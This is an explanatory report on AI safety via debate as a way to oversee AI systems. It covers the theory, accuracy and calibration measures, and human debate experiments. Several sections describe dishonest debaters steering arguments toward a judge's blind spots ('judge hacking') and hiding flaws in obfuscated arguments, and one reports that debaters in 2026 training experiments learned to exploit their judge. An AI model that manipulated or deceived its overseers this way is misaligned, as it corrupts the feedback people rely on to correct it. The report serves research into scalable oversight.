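# Which judge characteristics decide whether adversarial debate tracks truth

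## How debate before a judge works and how its accuracy is measured

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone may still recognise it. Debate fails when the judge finds the false answer more convincing, and how often that happens depends on both the judge and the debaters.

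Debate is a response to a problem in how developers now train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this produces models that merely sound truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, where someone who doesn't understand the science can't tell which draft is better. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback in such cases scalable oversight.

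### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game with a winner and a loser. Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. During training, a model plays against a copy of itself, as Go programs do, and the judge's verdict is the reward, so the model learns whatever wins. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, and that answer should by then be one it could defend.

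In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference may change with every statement, so the verdict can depend on when the judge stops listening. The debaters also follow a single line of argument, ignoring the beaches, the summer weather and other destinations such as Hawaii. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to read, but it tests the question fairly only if both debaters are good enough to pick the line of argument that decides the answer.

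The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a lying debater will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. The truth advantage is the edge that comes from arguing for the correct answer, and it is not guaranteed to be positive. Irving and colleagues had formal results about ideal judges, but they thought the assumption needed to be tested by experiment for real ones. They worried, among other things, that people might believe whatever they want to hear. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that only experiments on people could resolve such uncertainties.

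*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a debate-trained AI agent would not sabotage research inside an AI company. The argument has four premises: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the agent stays mostly honest once deployed, and the setting tolerates some errors. The second premise fails if skilled liars can reliably fool the judge.

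Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the six pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, and the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance. The honest program won 88.9% of the time under these rules, but only 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance.

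Irving and colleagues deliberately gave these programs more information than the judge instead of better reasoning, which is harder to arrange. Many later experiments did the same. Irving raised the issue again in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking in what way the debaters know more. In a task such as wiring a house, their advantage may not come from having a text that the judge lacks.

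### One debate, turn by turn

In an invented example of a common type of experimental debate, two debaters argue about why Osgood, the ship's mechanic in a science fiction story, unplugs the radio. One has to argue that he wants to save power, and the other has to argue for the correct answer, that he wants to stop the captain from calling for rescue. Both debaters have the whole story. The judge starts with only the question and the two answers, and gives each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

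The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The first quotes Osgood telling the crew that the batteries won't last the night with the radio on. The second quotes a line in which Osgood counts the years of prison he faces at home. The batteries seem more relevant to the judge, who moves to 65% for saving power. In the next round, the first debater dismisses the prison line as part of a flashback that has nothing to do with the radio. The second quotes the sentence right after Osgood's speech about the batteries: "It was a good lie, and he had practised it." The judge moves to 90% for the captain and ends the debate.

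Software marks the genuine quotations, so neither debater can pass off an invented line as a quotation. Nothing verifies the rest of what they write. The judge can't look up whether the prison line comes from a flashback, so has to rely on whether the opponent disputes it. A judge who stopped after the opening statements would have picked the wrong answer.

In this report, this design is called hidden-text debate. Its stories usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 questions, each with four answer options, about English texts that average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find the difficult questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. If most of them got a question wrong, it went into the HARD subset, which holds about half the questions. When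 three readers had unlimited time, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

The answers are in the text, but readers don't find them with a quick look. Debate experimenters keep the correct option and one wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because the stories are fiction, human judges have almost nothing to go on beforehand. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges began within five percentage points of even odds in 91% of debates.

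### What to compare judge accuracy with

Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. To measure how debate affects it, experimenters need a comparison condition without debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used three. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the options but no arguments. In consultancy, one adviser argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. In the full-access condition, the judge reads the source text and answers without help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call the judge who answers directly "naive" and the one with the text an "expert".

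The gain from debate is judge accuracy after debate minus accuracy in one of these conditions. Suppose judges of a hidden-text debate are right 75% of the time. With invented figures for the other conditions:

| Condition | Judge accuracy there | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 50% | +25 points |
| Consultancy | 75% | none |
| Full access to the text | 90% | −15 points |

The first row may show only that quotations are informative, since the debaters gave the judge quotations from a text that the direct-answering judge never saw. The second row is worse for debate because it means the opponent added nothing. The loss in the third row is expected, and it wouldn't count against debate when the judge can't read or understand the source.

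When judges already know something about a question, their accuracy without a debate can't be assumed to be 50%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked the same judges before and after the debate. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In one of their tests with AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance, though it remained far above the humans' accuracy.

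### The objection to consultancy

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge can consult only one expert, who may be lying. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but conceded that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that someone who wanted a question answered would not tell the adviser to defend a random side. If the adviser may choose, and training rewards it for being convincing, it will choose the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for, even if it would rather deceive. If an adviser would pick the right answer 90% of the time and the judge always believes it, the judge is right 90% of the time when the adviser chooses its side, but only 50% when the side is assigned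 at random. A debate with 75% accuracy would therefore do better than an adviser with an assigned side but worse than one free to choose.

Julian Michael answered in the comments that a judge who gets 90% by deferring isn't supervising anything. He argued that the even split starts every method with no information, so any difference in results shows how much information the method supplies. An adviser who chooses which side to argue should therefore be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses. Another commenter disputed the premise, arguing that someone who hears only one side may find the truth no more convincing than the falsehood. The commenter could write a plausible case that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge might accept whichever one they read, whereas a debate would at least make them compare the two.

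Roger accepted assigned-side consultancy as a way to debug a debate protocol, and that seems to be roughly what it is good for. If judges are more accurate with debate than with this kind of consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent helps when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right, but poor evidence that debate beats asking a mostly reliable AI and believing it. Some later experimenters therefore switched to fairer versions of consultancy.

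### Accuracy and the incentive to tell the truth

If debate is meant to train honest systems, it must reward honesty, and judge accuracy can be a bad guide to whether it does. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a method in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give the judge over 90% accuracy, even though it would have rewarded the AI just as much for lying.

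Their alternative is the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true one, and p(false) is the probability when it argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations, and in this example the judge tends to believe the AI whichever answer it defends. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero. When two identical debaters make their arguments simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is honest, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the measure rises and falls with the judge's confidence in the correct answer. The incentive therefore increases with the judge's accuracy in that kind of debate,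 but it doesn't always do so in consultancy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which makes the score twice the gap between the two probabilities, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, so the judge believed lying consultants almost as readily as truthful ones. Direct answering, which rewards the AI more for agreeing with what the judge already thinks, scored 1.24. Debate's lead over direct answering was small, as was the experiment, and the AI lied only because its prompt told it to.

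Plain accuracy also overstates the skill of a judge who always gives the same verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked judges whether an AI's solution to a problem was right. One of the models could solve 73.7% of the coding problems on its own, so a judge who approved all its solutions would be about 74% accurate. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which calculates one score for right solutions and another for wrong ones, then averages them. A judge who approved everything would have a macro-F1 of about 0.42.

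### Calibration

A judge's confidence can matter as much as the verdict. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who states 90% confidence on ten questions should get nine right. Michael and colleagues measured calibration by expected calibration error. They sorted judgments by stated confidence into bins ten percentage points wide and compared stated confidence with the share correct in each bin. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of judgments in each bin. For example, if a judge is right on seven of ten judgments made at 90% confidence, the gap in that bin is 0.2. If the judge is also right on six of ten made at 60%, the gap in that bin is zero and the overall error is 0.1.

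Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they put on the correct answer. This rule encourages honest probabilities because overstating confidence lowers a judge's expected score. A judge who stays at 50% loses one point, one who puts 90% on the correct answer loses 0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer loses 3.3.

An unsure judge can abstain or ask for another round, but a confidently wrong one passes the error into training. Even in Michael and colleagues' debates between skilled humans, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the highest levels, were right less than half the time, though most of them had read debates that the experimenters had manipulated to exploit a bias.

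### How judges differ

Eight traits of the judge are at issue, and experiments often change several at once. Subject knowledge is what the judge already knows about the topic. Access to text is whether the judge can read the source that the debaters quote. A physicist without the paper and a layman with it are both at a disadvantage, but they need different kinds of help. Reasoning ability is a separate trait, since a judge who has every fact may still be unable to follow a proof. A weak judge is one less capable than the debaters at the task under debate.

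Debating experience is familiarity with the debate format, gained by judging debates or taking part in them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* treats it separately from familiarity with the subject, which in that study was detective stories and mystery puzzles. Judges who reported more of either kind of experience were not more accurate.

A judge's prior belief is what they thought about the question or topic before the debate, and they can hold one without knowing the subject. Carro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in the topics and arranged for about half to start with a true general belief and half with a false one. Irving and colleagues had earlier raised concerns about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They cited evidence that some people are more prone to it than others, and mixed evidence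 on whether time pressure makes it worse.

Time covers how long the judge can read and how many rounds the judge can request. Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 from a judge's score for each extra round, which gave judges a reason to stop early. Checking habits are how the judge uses the time. A judge can treat a speech as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarise, in the terms Elasky and colleagues use. For example, when a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, one judge works through the program with that input, while another only notes that the critic disagrees.

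The last trait is response to style, meaning how much length, fluency, confidence or emotion sways the judge when the content stays the same. Quanta Magazine reports evidence that longer arguments can sway AI judges. Judge exploitation, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking, is winning by appealing to a systematic error of this kind or to a false prior belief. It produces one wrong answer in a single debate, but a model trained with a reward for every win may learn to repeat it.

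## What theory requires of the judge

The formal case for debate starts with a judge who has little computing power but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues model this judge as a computer program that reads a statement and answers true or false in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

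How much the judge can settle depends on how many turns the debaters take. Working alone, the judge can answer only questions in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a debater, Alice, may offer a solution for the judge to check, the class becomes NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to complete. If her opponent, Bob, may then attack the solution, Alice should win whenever she has a move x that survives every possible reply y. Writing H for the judge's verdict on a question q, this condition is:

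∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds a "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula, and most computer scientists believe it also adds problems to the class. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

### How a dispute narrows to one claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting prime numbers. In a small version, the debaters disagree about how many primes there are from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must split the range in half and state a count for each half. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice must split that one too.

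| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and rules for Bob. Alice could not have avoided this, because her two counts must add up to her previous total, and if that total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. If she had said six at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to choose. A range of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds of halving, and the judge never has to count the primes.

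The judge has to check that each pair of counts adds up, hold Alice to what she said earlier, and decide correctly whether the last number is prime. That decision is the most demanding part, because Alice chooses where to put her false prime. In a debate about the numbers from 1 to 128, she could put it at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. Her counts for ranges without 91 would all be true, so Bob would have to follow her to 91. A judge who was right about every number except 91 would be over 99% accurate on single numbers, but would be fooled in every debate by a liar who knew about that mistake.

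In a real debate, Bob could point out that 7 × 13 is 91, and most judges would accept the correction. It is less clear that he could correct a mistake about someone's motives, or about which of two experiments is more convincing. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem only as an analogy.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

The theorem also depends on Bob always knowing which half is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what can go wrong when he doesn't, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

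In their example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on that being hard. He can only guess, so the debate will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factor, and the judge will rule for Alice.

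The judge in this example answers the final question correctly, so more skill at checking final claims would not help. The judge could reject any argument with so many parts, but honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too and would then lose.

*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed one solution, in which the debaters write out the whole argument in pieces that a person could check, instead of narrowing the dispute step by step. An honest debater then needs only polynomial computation to win. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the result, a dishonest debater gains no advantage from using exponentially more. The drawback is the amount of writing, since a debater defending a large program would have to document how and why every part of it works. The judge may have to answer only one question but must answer it correctly,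 and a complete argument that people can check has to exist.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's task. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. If Alice got the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob's probability was.

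Suppose Alice divides her argument into ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them, because she would have to find it herself to be rewarded for it.

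Bob can use the same tactic against some honest arguments. If a proof has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them would ruin it, a little doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion look unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, one in four of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke its main theorem, but the mistake has since been fixed.

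The judge in these proofs is an oracle, a function that returns the human answer to any small question. The proofs use the oracle's answers to define which small claims are true. They therefore guarantee at most that debate reaches the conclusion human judgment would support if people could answer all the small questions. If people are wrong about some of those questions, debate may reproduce the error.

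### How much the judge has to check

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured this by the number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must inspect. In their basic method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge inspects at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion steps.

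Debates in which the judge inspects a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can provably decide essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't inspect many fewer. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20 bits, and letting the judge choose at random which bits to inspect hardly lowers it.

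The judge uses most of those bits only to find where to look, and so makes just one small check. This is encouraging for a judge with little time, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, as in the original theorem. They also assume that the debaters know exactly how the judge reaches a verdict and use this knowledge to find the step to check. They leave open what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works, for example when the judge is a large language model.

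Debate requires more when the debaters have limited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler successor to prover-estimator debate. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, as it would be if she said that 50 out of 99 papers support her, since one bad paper would overturn the majority. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which one is false. The debate then continues on the claim he picked.

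If Alice is lying, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim. Over d levels of argument, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this could be as low as 1 in 1,024. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her at least once, far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion final claims in an argument that splits into 99 parts at each of the five levels.

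This protocol improves on its predecessor because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and because the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same arguments if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To do better, the designers would have to know something about how people arrive at their answers.

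Rare mistakes by the judge matter when only one debate in a thousand exposes a lie. Suppose the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong at random. Over 3,000 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 30 and a lying Alice about 33, a difference too small to tell them apart. The judge could reduce random mistakes by answering each final question several times or by asking other people, but this would not help with a mistake that everyone makes every time.

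### When competition protects a naive listener

Economists have also studied how far a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered informed parties who may be vague or leave things out but can't state anything false, because the decision-maker can verify what they say.

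A sceptical listener may need to hear from only one interested party. Suppose someone selling a car says it has done under 100,000 miles. A sceptical buyer assumes it has done almost exactly 100,000, because a seller with a better figure would have given it. The seller therefore does better to give the true figure, unless the car really is at the limit. This requires the buyer to know what the seller could have disclosed, and that the seller wants the car to seem better than it is. A naive buyer may instead assume a typical mileage below 100,000 and pay too much.

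Competition protects even the naive buyer if the informed parties' interests are opposed enough. Opposed enough means that whenever the buyer is about to make the wrong decision, at least one party prefers the decision the buyer would make with all the facts, and so has a reason to reveal what is missing. A second car dealer doesn't provide this protection if both dealers' cars have the same hidden defect, because neither dealer gains by mentioning it. The buyer then still needs to be sceptical.

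AI debate meets the condition about opposed interests when one debater argues for the correct answer and only one can win. If the judge leans towards the wrong answer, the honest debater has an incentive to change the judge's mind. The condition fails if both debaters can choose their answers and settle on the same false one.

The requirement that nobody can lie is harder to meet. Hidden-text debate meets it only for quotations. Irving and colleagues noted that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Relying on the opponent to dispute false statements works only if the opponent would notice the problem and could explain it. Obfuscated arguments violate this condition because the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is.

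The naive listener in Milgrom and Roberts's analysis doesn't suspect that people are withholding facts, but reasons correctly from the facts they disclose, and so makes the right decision once all the facts are out. A real judge may see the decisive quotation and still misunderstand it. The honest debater can explain it again, but competition between the debaters doesn't guarantee that the judge will understand. The result therefore supports debate much more as a remedy for missing information than as a remedy for poor reasoning.

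### Errors that a debater can predict

Irving and Askell wanted their proposed experiments to show how well ordinary people judge debates without training, whether researchers can identify the good judges, whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on another, and whether training helps. A theorem can't answer these questions because it assumes what the judge will do. Irving and Askell suggested using people as debaters as well as judges, so that the experiments could begin before AI systems were able to debate.

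The safety case sketch by Buhl, Irving and colleagues lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving distinguished random from systematic errors in human input. He modelled a person as a source of answers that vary from one occasion to the next. A surrounding procedure determines when to ask for a judgment, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges. Asking often enough can overcome random errors, but the procedure must also cope with systematic ones.

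Systematic errors are more dangerous in debate than in an ordinary survey because the debaters can look for them. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) sketches an analysis in which debaters steer the argument towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots", much as Alice steered the count of primes towards 91. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper treats as crucial the judge's worst performance on any claim a debater could steer towards, so a good average score on a fixed set of questions would not be enough. In the training experiments of 2026, some debaters learned to exploit their judge.

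In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have examined human judgment too little, given how much AI training depends on it. They want researchers to study weaknesses such as bias, limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work outside one's expertise. In debate, a short final check reduces the attention the judge needs, and breaking a problem into simple parts may reduce the expertise needed, but neither removes a bias that affects how the judge sees the final claim.

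*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a more pessimistic theorem, that weak judges can't reliably settle complex adversarial disputes. It proposes that the advisers instead resolve their own disagreements, or identify the exact point on which they differ and let the judge check it. This would give the judge the same kind of small question as in the prime-counting debate. However, the advisers would have to cooperate to find it, so the method seems riskier when one of them wants to deceive.

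### Juries and shared errors

Using several judges can reduce mistakes. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, as *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) states it, if jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and approaches certainty. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

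If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is, by the same calculation, right less often than a single judge. The last column of the table below is for judges who are also right 60% of the time on average, but who share a bias. Each is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the remaining third, where the bias misleads them.

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Right 60% on average, with a shared bias |
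|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 63.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 65.6% |

Adding more judges with the shared bias cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 66.7%, because a large jury is almost always right about the first group of questions and almost always wrong about the rest. This limit assumes that the mix of questions stays the same. If a debater could make every question trigger the shared bias, each judge would be right 20% of the time, compared with 60% on the original mix of questions. A jury would then do worse than a single judge, with three judges reaching the right verdict in 10.4% of debates and seven in 3.3%.

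Voudouris proposes juries as only a partial remedy because they help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors when the jurors share a bias. The makeup of the jury therefore matters more than its size. Carro and colleagues tested juries and found that larger panels of AI judges were no more reliable than smaller ones.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, even outside debate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the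 best single judge, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. Choosing models that make different mistakes might help more, but that would require knowing in advance which questions each one gets wrong.

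## Human debaters and judges who cannot read the source text

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University published three experiments in which people argued about QuALITY stories in front of human judges. In two of them, the judges could look at the story for a limited time, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. In the third, the judges saw only what the debaters quoted and had no time limit, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The researchers also changed many other things between the experiments, so the results do not show that debate works once the judge has enough time.

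### Ninety seconds with the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, backed by one to three snippets of up to 250 characters copied from the story. When a judge chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, which is harder to defend. Neither writer replied to the other.

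The 194 judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full story, enough to search it but not to read its roughly 5,000 words. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets for both answers, and the story with both the snippets and the arguments. No judge saw the same question twice.

The table gives their accuracy for three groups of questions. In one group, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers in earlier tests. In another, people who had read the whole story considered it the best decoy. In the third, which contains about half the questions, both were true.

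| What judges saw | Fooled hurried readers | Best decoy for full readers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and snippets | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Judges in every group did better with snippets, which were quotations picked out by the opposing writers. They did slightly worse when they also had the writers' arguments about the quotations than with snippets alone. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. Twenty-one said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

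Every ten extra words in an argument also made the judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra snippet made them 4.2 points more likely. Arguments for correct answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favoring longer arguments could not help the judges find the truth.

### Five minutes and a rebuttal

For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers hired writers to rebut existing arguments so that the two sides would respond to each other. In a sample they checked, 90% of the rebuttals on the correct side and 85% on the wrong side clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

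They also chose their judges more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges decided once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes for each decision and the story available throughout. For comparison, the judges answered other questions with only the story and the snippets.

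Judges could abstain, and the researchers tried two payment schemes. Abstaining paid best for judges who were less than 60% sure under one scheme and less than 75% sure under the other.

Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on judges' accuracy. With the 60% threshold, judges who had read both were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges without them were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the 75% threshold, judges were right 64.7% of the time with the arguments and 66.7% without, and wrong about 13% of the time either way.

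Under the stricter scheme, judges' accuracy was about four points higher after the rebuttals than before them. Judges who saw no rebuttals improved almost as much between their two decisions, so the second look at the story is a more likely cause than the rebuttals.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that some of the questions didn't suit debate. The honest writer could point to the facts when one answer was plainly false, but when the question was about something like the mood of a story, both answers were partly defensible and the arguments were about equally convincing.

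### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues ran the experiment in which the judge could not see the story. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student with six years' training in Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged two questions about the same story. The researchers used only hard questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would seldom settle the question.

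Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation. Two debaters could therefore reveal no more than about 1.8% of an average story per round. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, ask for particular lines and tell them how likely each answer now seemed, and then decided whether to continue the debate. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge both speeches only when both were ready.

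A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that debate and consultancy rounds had equal amounts of text. Judges knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would have seemed to be defending a wrong answer.

The researchers also tried GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, as debater and consultant. All the judges were human.

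| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number judged | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Judges scored ten points higher with human debate than with human consultancy (p = 0.04), and the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

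The evidence for the ten-point gap is fragile. The percentages correspond to 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If one more debate verdict had been wrong, p would have been about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers started the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates, and the participants changed over that time. When they allowed for differences between judges, the gap was still significant, but only barely (p = 0.049). Debate probably did help these judges, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

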